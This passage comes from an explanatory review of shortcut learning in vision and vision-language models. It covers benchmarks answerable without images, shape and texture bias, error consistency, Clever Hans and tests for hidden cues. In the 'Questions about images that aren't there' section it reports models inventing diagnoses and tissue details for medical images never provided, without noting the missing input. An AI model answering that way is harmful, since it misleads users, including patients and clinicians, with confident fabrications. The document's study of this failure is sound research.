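Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it is especially strong in vision-language models because developers usually build them on an already extensively trained language model. The text side then starts close to its best performance and leaves the image side little to learn from. The loss formula doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

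Geirhos and colleagues point out that some features are easier to extract than others. Computing an object's shape from pixels takes a particular series of steps, whereas some learned rules depend on a single pixel. Besides texture, networks have learned to rely on fine patterns that people can barely see. Animals can also rely on one signal and miss another. Once they have learned that a flash of light predicts food, they sometimes fail to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

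Developers commonly make a test set by splitting their data at random. The copyright tags then appear in the test images of horses as often as in the training images so, as with the stars and moons, the test can't reveal the shortcut. More data from the same source doesn't help, because those images have the tags too.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could improve on VSI-Bench without seeing the videos its questions are about. The questions were generated from templates by a program, and the videos show rooms. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 more questions made from the same templates but about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they withheld the videos, the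 score rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the 20.4-point gain is little evidence that the model had become much better at understanding rooms.

### Questions about images that aren't there

The older cases concern small networks trained for one task. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in large commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without any image. They counted a response as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

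The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described microscopic structures appropriate to that tissue. When asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, though the prompt in that experiment stated that one image was attached. Mirages were also less frequent in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces the researchers used.

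The 60% figure may be somewhat high, because another model, GPT-5, decided which responses counted as mirages. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o-mini and compared its judgments with human labels on 420 responses from their own experiment. Only about half of the responses it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. This result can't be applied directly to the 60% figure, because the judge was a different model and many of the questions came with a wrong image instead of no image.

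Asadi and colleagues also tested whether models could answer correctly without the images. They ran Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. Without the visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

This ratio makes no allowance for lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. If we first subtract from both scores the 20% expected from guessing among five options, the ratio is 57%. The results are also inconsistent. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was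 greater than the gain from adding them. But the counts they report from filtering the benchmarks imply that Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, so the gain was larger. The counts may come from a separate run, which would mean the figures vary a good deal from run to run.

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, the model beat every large multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described findings on X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference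 explanations.

Unlike the radiologists, the model had studied 100,000 questions from the same source as the held-out questions, so it could use what it had learned about which answers tend to go with which wordings. We can therefore learn about the benchmark's questions from this comparison, but not about who reads X-rays better. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested two radiologists and a panel of open models on a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the models scored between 50% and 73%.

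Later models differ in how often they answer questions about an image they haven't been given. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) removed the pictures from 950 questions about flaws in generated images and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time. Opus 4.6's answers without the image were right for only 19.6% of the pictures. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of models, including GPT-5.6, on questions from specialist medical exams. It found that the models got more useful information from the question text than from the image, and did worse on questions where the image mattered most.

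The problem was still common among open models in 2026. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten of them, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, questions paired with a blank or unrelated image. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

They also tested the training explanation by changing what Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned from. After further training on ordinary pairs of questions and matching images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images, with "I can't answer" as the target, brought the rate on blank images to zero but left it at 92% on unrelated images. Adding unrelated images as well brought the overall rate down to 6%, but the model then declined 22% of the questions that came with the right image, up from 2%. These results fit the idea that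 models answer without evidence because training never shows them a case where they shouldn't. However, instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90% without any training, so some of the rise to 96% may come from learning to answer more directly.

### Can use the image, or does use it?

A high score without images proves that the benchmark permits a shortcut, but not that the model takes it when the image is there. A doctor who could guess most diagnoses from the patient's history might still look carefully at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. *MedQA-MM* (2026) gives the same warning, having found 54% accuracy from text alone and 63% with images across 13 set-ups of open models.

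*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would give 20%. To find the cue it was using, the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make a question easier, and with the image GPT-5's accuracy did rise, to 90.9%. Without the image, it fell to 20%. GPT-5 had evidently been using the wrong options listed alongside the right answer, for example by picking up on which diseases examiners tend to list together.

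For 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text but replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% on the originals to 51.7% on the altered versions, which they read as a sign of brittleness. But the altered score also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its earlier answers, it could have been right only on questions it had originally got wrong, so it would have scored at most 16.7%.

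Lotfinia and colleagues used swaps on a larger scale, with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, either with the same right answer or with the opposite one. A model that uses the relevant finding should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Here is how five multimodal models behaved on the questions they had originally answered correctly:

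| Model | Changed answer, same label (%) | Changed answer, opposite label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its answers didn't depend on the X-rays. Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers changed when the picture changed, but they didn't depend on the finding. The first three models used the finding, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray contradicted those answers.

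Removing the X-rays tests what a model does without an image, which varies between models and can be a poor guide to how a model uses an image. Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of its originally correct answers without any image. That result alone would suggest that it nearly ignored the X-rays, but swapping them showed that its answers followed the finding. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, so removal can't show how it uses one.

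Even a model that uses the image may rely on the wrong features of it, as the horse classifier did. *CueClash* (2026) reports that recent vision-language models, with Claude Opus 5.5 among those tested, judge how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space largely by where they appear in the two-dimensional image.

### How common are shortcuts?

The published cases can't be used to estimate how often models rely on shortcuts. Researchers choose datasets in which they suspect a problem, and a paper is less interesting if it finds that a classifier recognises horses by their shape. To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw models and tasks from a defined population and report every result, including those where no shortcut was found.

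The few studies that apply one test to several datasets find large differences between the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks that were each limited to a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative scans, a diagnostic model could exploit the same cue. Sharpness and contrast each separated the scans in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

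Brown and colleagues found similar variation among benchmarks for vision-language models. They trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every question. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 4.1 on VideoMME, a general video benchmark, but lowered it by 0.7 on MMMU, which consists of college-level questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to its prior knowledge of the subjects, so a benchmark can be free of telltale patterns in its answers and still have questions that models can answer without the images.

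Designers can remove some of these cues. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark on brain scans, balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, spread the correct options evenly over the positions and deleted the names of the source datasets from the questions. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6%, about 5 points above chance. But designers can remove only the patterns they think of, just as a network that detects differences in sharpness would have missed the copyright tag on the horse photos.

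## How similar are people and models when both are measured?

The copyright tags and missing X-rays show what particular models relied on, but not how much models in general differ from people. To measure that, researchers give people and models the same inputs and compare their responses. In most of these experiments, the task is to recognise everyday objects in pictures.

### Shape against texture

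The cat with elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to give objects from one category the texture of a different one. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks, which analyse an image by passing small filters over it. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The researchers told them there was no right answer. The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

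shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Much of the networks' preference for texture came from their training images. Texture is enough to label most of ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its design.

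A shape bias of 81% doesn't mean that the network recognises shapes as people do. The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If one network gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 100 images, and another gives 8 and 2 and gets the other 90 wrong, both score 80%. This matters because many of the images were hard for both people and networks, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds. The score can also rise without the network getting better at using shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background of the conflict images, leaving it only on the object. The scores of ordinary networks then rose about as much as they would have after training on repainted pictures.

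In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in images, rather than putting these cues in conflict, and measured how well people and networks performed without the suppressed cue. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts rather than the whole outline. The disagreement with the earlier result may come partly from the conflict images, in which the texture fills the whole picture and the object's outline appears only once. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Someone reviewing a medical model therefore can't assume it has the biases of a network trained on everyday photographs.

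### Errors on the same images

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images even if they work in completely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured whether people and networks get the same images wrong more often than chance would predict. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

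expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

*Error consistency* is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 84% of images, κ is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. In a set of 100 images, each observer makes ten errors. We would expect them to share one error by chance, and 84% agreement means they share two. If they shared none, they would still agree on 80 images, which is why raw agreement is misleading. If they shared all ten, κ would be 1.

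On the shape–texture conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 therefore made much the same errors, which were different from the errors people made.

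People presumably recognise objects in broadly similar ways, yet the κ between them is only 0.331, far below 1, because attention lapses and individuals differ. A model should be judged against that figure. Even a model that reached it might use a different procedure, and Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. κ also doesn't record which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, κ counts the two as agreeing.

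*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and rotated photographs. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time. The gap in error consistency closed only partly. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and shape–texture conflicts), but not on the other twelve.

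Models trained on more images generally did better, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, came close to people on several measures. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. As evidence, they found that two copies of one network trained on different data agreed less with each other than two very different networks trained on the same data.

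The same experiments give another reason to distrust a high shape bias. Five versions of ResNet-50 had been trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool them. The stronger this training, the higher their shape bias, and all five had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models. But rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

Scaling up the models brought their scores even closer to people's. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a version of ViT-22B, a very large network trained on about 4 billion images, compared with 96% for people. Another version, fine-tuned on larger images, had the highest error consistency with people recorded up to then. The texture bias of earlier networks is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks.

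Small differences in κ mean little. In the example of 100 images, one more shared error would raise κ by 0.11, which is more than ResNet-50's entire score. Klein, Meyen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for published values in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). The general gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models were not statistically significant. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test built for models trained on images from across the web, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The paper concludes that the differences between them are still quite large. That is hard to judge because only one person saw each image, so nobody can calculate how consistent people were with one another on that test.

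### Important regions

Shape bias and error consistency don't identify which part of a picture a prediction depends on. To study this in people, researchers have collected *importance maps* through two online games. In both, one player reveals the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising it, and a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499.

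Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They ranked the pixels of each image by importance, once for people and once for the network, and correlated the rankings. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated at 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's score by that figure. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the human level. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached 22%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, similarity to people fell as accuracy rose.

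Even these scores may overstate how similar the networks are to people. People tend to click near the middle of an image, so Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this map, which contains no information about the particular image.

People and networks could also depend on the same region in different ways. One observer may recognise a dog from its eyes and nose, while another needs the whole head. To test this, the researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels in 200 pictures and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. They compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the picture was revealed. Here, too, the more accurate networks were less like people.

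The gap in errors narrowed on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, whereas Fel and colleagues found the decline on ordinary photographs, so the two results need not conflict. *Beyond accuracy* had also found that more accurate networks were less consistent with people on ImageNet photographs, though with only two human observers. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report the same pattern on three benchmarks of primate vision, where similarity has stopped rising with accuracy and in some cases has fallen. As Fel and colleagues acknowledge, the best networks may have found better features than people use, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations.

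An overlap score also depends on two indirect measures. A saliency map may not show accurately what the network used, and Clicktionary players click on what they think will help a partner, which may not be what made them recognise the object. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that Clicktionary maps were at best weakly related to maps of what draws people's gaze, so a network could match one kind of human map and not the other.

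### Training models towards people

Training can reduce the dissimilarity. Fel and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises a network when its saliency map differs from the human one. For a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly, the overlap rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. The increase in overlap is weak evidence of changed grounds, because the training rewarded it. The stronger evidence is that the network also became more like people in the test with partly hidden animals, which the training had not targeted.

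Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks on a different kind of human judgement, taken from the odd-one-out task. In this task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. A network can do the task too, because it turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the similarity of any two pictures can be calculated from their representations. The network's odd one out is the picture left over from the most similar pair.

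There are too few human judgements to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers proceeded in stages:

1. They adjusted the representations of a large model, SigLIP-So400m, until its choices matched people's choices about 1,854 objects, including how divided people were. On new triplets, this "teacher" model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The researchers put the highest achievable figure at 66.7%, because people disagree with one another.
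2. They had the teacher sort the ImageNet pictures into broad groups, drew triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's similarities for each triplet.
3. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce those similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

They then tested the networks on new judgements from 473 people. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which a network chose the same picture as most people. Random choice would give 33%.

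| Pictures in the triplet | Before (%) | After (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | up to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions, such as those between animals and plants. Some scores are higher than the agreement among people, shown in the last column. That column measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. A program that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, so scoring higher than people doesn't mean a network is more humanlike than a person.

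The fine-tuned networks also became uncertain about the triplets that people answered slowly. For broad distinctions, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. When the networks learned from one labelled picture per class, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

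One classifier originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training moved them towards other animals, a more human-like arrangement, and the gains on difficult photographs suggest that the change was substantive. But the training only rewards the right distances between pictures. A network could learn to place lizards near other animals partly by recognising desert sand, and only altering the sand would reveal that.

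Human similarity judgements are also an imperfect target. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that such judgements depend on context and direction. For example, people may judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. The method gives each pair a single similarity score for both directions and all contexts. Muttenthaler and colleagues list context, individual differences and cultural differences among the limitations of their work.

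### Vision-language models

Adding language to a vision model doesn't reliably make it more human-like. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models of that period on the shape–texture images. InstructBLIP with the Flan-T5-xl language model had a shape bias of 68.2% when answering questions, GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases, and larger language models didn't consistently score higher. On the odd-one-out triplets, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models that hadn't been fine-tuned, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the fine-tuned ones. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues trained multimodal language models on 66 dimensions derived from 4.70 million human odd-one-out judgements. This made the models'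 similarity judgements more consistent with people's, while their scores on standard benchmarks remained competitive.

Comparisons with human gaze, like the clicking games, need to control for habits that don't depend on the picture. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared where people looked with the regions that models weighted most heavily. For four models that the researchers trained themselves, people's tendency to look at the centre explained part of the match, but not all of it. The study also included Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Molmo's attention maps resembled a simple map of the edges in the picture more closely than any other model's did.

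Current models share at least one human error. In the Watanabe illusion, a short piece of a slanted line is visible inside a circle, and the viewer judges which of 11 dots in a column the line would reach if extended. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested 131 people along with GPT-5.5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. All the models erred in the same direction as people. This is weak evidence for the main picture, where the right answer is the top dot and every wrong answer is therefore too low, but the paper reports the same direction of error on a second question.

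The researchers could also recover the line's position from the output of the larger Qwen model's image-processing stage six to eight times more accurately than the model reported it, so the error must arise later. People might make the error at a similar stage or for an unrelated reason, and we can't tell which from matching answers.

### When the scores match

Models that match people equally well can do so in different ways. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared people's judgements of shapes with the representations at each layer of various networks. The match was always best at the final layer in convolutional networks, but it was best in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images and text. These networks can't all be processing shapes in the same sequence of steps as people, even if their best layers fit human judgements equally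 well.

A difference in scores can mislead too, if the test pictures suit one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small cut reduced human recognition by 71 percentage points but machine recognition by only 14. The researchers had chosen the cuts at the point where people fail, yet they took the difference as evidence that people use features that machines lack. When other researchers used a machine to choose the crops, a network's performance fell fairly sharply and people's fell only a little.

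Studies usually compare a model with an average of people's responses. This matters because grounds count as human-like if a competent person would use them. Suppose half of all people recognise a fox by its ears and half by its tail. The average map of the features people use marks both, so a model that uses only the ears will match it imperfectly, even though half the population uses the same grounds. A model that needs both features could match the average perfectly, even though no person recognises foxes that way. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to keep each person's responses separate and check whether the model falls within the range of individual people.

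## How much can a reviewer learn by testing behaviour alone?

### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse called Hans became famous in Germany because he seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a foot. A commission found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he solved the puzzle using behavioural tests alone, by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

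If Hans could calculate, it shouldn't matter whether the questioner knew the answer. In the arithmetic test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody but Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem when both men knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that the horse's being tired or unsettled couldn't explain the difference in results.

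| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently depended on something the questioner did. To find out whether he was using his eyes, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he could still see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 where he couldn't. In another 11 tests, Pfungst was unsure what the horse had seen.

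An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much less clear. Hans kept straining to look round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could say whether he had managed it. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would suggest that Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner. In the tests where he certainly couldn't see, he was right 24% of the time. A reviewer can make the same mistake by treating a feature as removed from a model's input when traces of it remain.

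Pfungst found the cue itself by watching von Osten, who unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking a question and raised his head with a tiny jerk when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, and 14 when he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until the 14th. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

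Von Osten thought instead that Hans could hear a question spoken silently in the mind, and he had test results to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong, always by tapping too many times. When he left it unblocked, Hans got all 28 right. But Pfungst got correct answers with the sound blocked, and even when he didn't silently ask the question. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Perhaps von Osten expected Hans to fail when the sound was blocked, and so didn't jerk his head, which was the real cue to stop tapping. That would explain the extra taps.

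### Withholding part of the input

In a *partial-input test*, a reviewer removes part of a model's input and measures how much accuracy remains. *MedQA-MM* (September 2026) reports such a test on 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images, taken from six collections. The table shows average accuracy across 13 configurations of open models from the MedGemma, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. Random guessing would get about 22%.

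| What the model received | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |

GPT-5.4 did better but showed the same pattern, with 73.3% on the full input, 61.6% without the image and 32.1% from the options alone.

The models gained from the images, but how much depended on what else they were given. Adding the image raised accuracy by 8.67 points when the model already had the question and options, and by 14.13 points when it had only the options. The first gain is presumably smaller because the question text already gives away some of the answers that the image would supply. A correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one, as the experiments with swapped X-rays showed.

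A low score on a partial input can mislead too. Brown and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, the multiple-choice questions from two visual benchmarks. It gave the right option an average probability of 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench, so the two seemed equally hard to guess. After the researchers trained it on other questions from the same benchmark, these averages rose to 29.5% and 39.1%. VSI-Bench contained regularities that a model could exploit once it had seen enough examples. In CV-Bench, which they also examined, 64 of the questions about which object is closer involve books, and books are the right answer in 60 of them.

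*MedQA-MM* reports a similar result for answer options. A small model trained on the options and details such as their length and the dataset's name answered 58% of the questions in one collection correctly, where guessing would get 20%. A model under review may have learned such patterns from training data made in the same way as the test, so a reviewer should run partial-input tests with a model trained on similar questions as well as with an untrained one.

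### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, the cue and the right answer differed, so the number of taps showed whether Hans was following the cue or working out the answer. The sentence pairs that shared all their words, and that BERT got wrong, tested BERT in the same way. To design these pairs, someone first had to suspect that BERT was counting shared words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers.

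Their program shows a language model batches of training examples without labels and asks it for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. Each proposal must include a short function that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". The program runs this function on the labelled examples. It keeps a pattern if it occurs with one label more often than chance would explain and the association also holds in a separate part of the data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the odds that the right label is "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears as when it doesn't.

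A model trained on MNLI may or may not use this association. To find out, the program looks at counter-examples, which are texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. A model that relies on the cue will wrongly assign the associated label to these texts more often than to texts without the cue.

Suppose that 120 sentence pairs contain "never" but aren't contradictions, and a model labels 48 of them (40%) as contradictions. Among 600 other pairs that aren't contradictions and don't contain the word, it makes the same mistake 90 times (15%). These numbers are invented. The test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that such a difference typically varies by chance:

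z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.15 are the two rates, n₁ = 120 and n₂ = 600 are the group sizes, and p = 138/720 ≈ 0.192 is the combined rate. The denominator is about 0.039, so z is about 6.4. If "never" had no connection with the mistake, z would exceed 1.64 only 5% of the time.

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the result, but the word "never" may still not be the cause. Pairs that contain it may also have longer sentences or more unusual subjects, and the model may be responding to those. Ravuru and Srivastava use this test only to decide which cues to examine with a more resource-intensive test.

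### Removing one cue

The more expensive test uses a *counterfactual edit*, a minimal change that removes the cue but leaves the right label the same. GPT-4o writes the edit. The program then runs the code for the cue to confirm that it has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the two sentences are still related in the same way. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on what went wrong. The researchers then measure how much the edit changes the probability of the associated label:

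Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

They conclude that the model uses the cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, because previous work had established which cues each uses. Of the ten cues their program selected from MNLI, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results held across three training runs of each model. A strong association in the data didn't guarantee that a model had learned to use it. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the edits didn't confirm that cue for either model.

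These edits are imperfect interventions. Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 kept the right label. A rewrite can also change other properties of a sentence, and when several cues occur in one text, GPT-4o removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. In a second experiment, on classifiers that detect toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both models. When GPT-4o had to remove one cue and keep the others, one of the ten was no longer confirmed for BERT.

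*MedQA-MM* arranges these kinds of evidence as a ladder:

1. A *screened* cue is one that a rule or a model has flagged as suspicious.
2. An *ablation-supported* cue occurs in a question that models can still answer when part of the input is missing.
3. A *repair-supported* cue is one whose removal, by a small edit, changes how models answer.
4. An *expert-validated* cue is one for which medical experts have also judged that the edit weakens the cue and leaves a medically valid question.

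A cue can be common and still have little effect on a model's accuracy. The researchers screened 13,940 images and found arrows, circles or other added marks on 4,970. They erased such marks from the images for 200 questions where the marks pointed to the relevant finding. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, although GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 3.55.

Three cues in the wording of the options had clearer effects. GPT-5.4 rewrote the options to remove each cue, and the researchers ran every model 20 times on the original and edited versions. The averages below cover 17 model configurations, including three sizes of GPT-5.4.

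| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Average change in accuracy (points) | Change for GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 | −1.8 |
| Only the right option has a certain kind of phrase, such as one about location or direction | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 |
| Wrong options stand out through words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 |

For GPT-5.4, all three changes were small enough to be due to chance, but Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points when the right option was no longer the longest. A reviewer therefore has to test the specific model in question, because a group's average can be far above or below that model's result.

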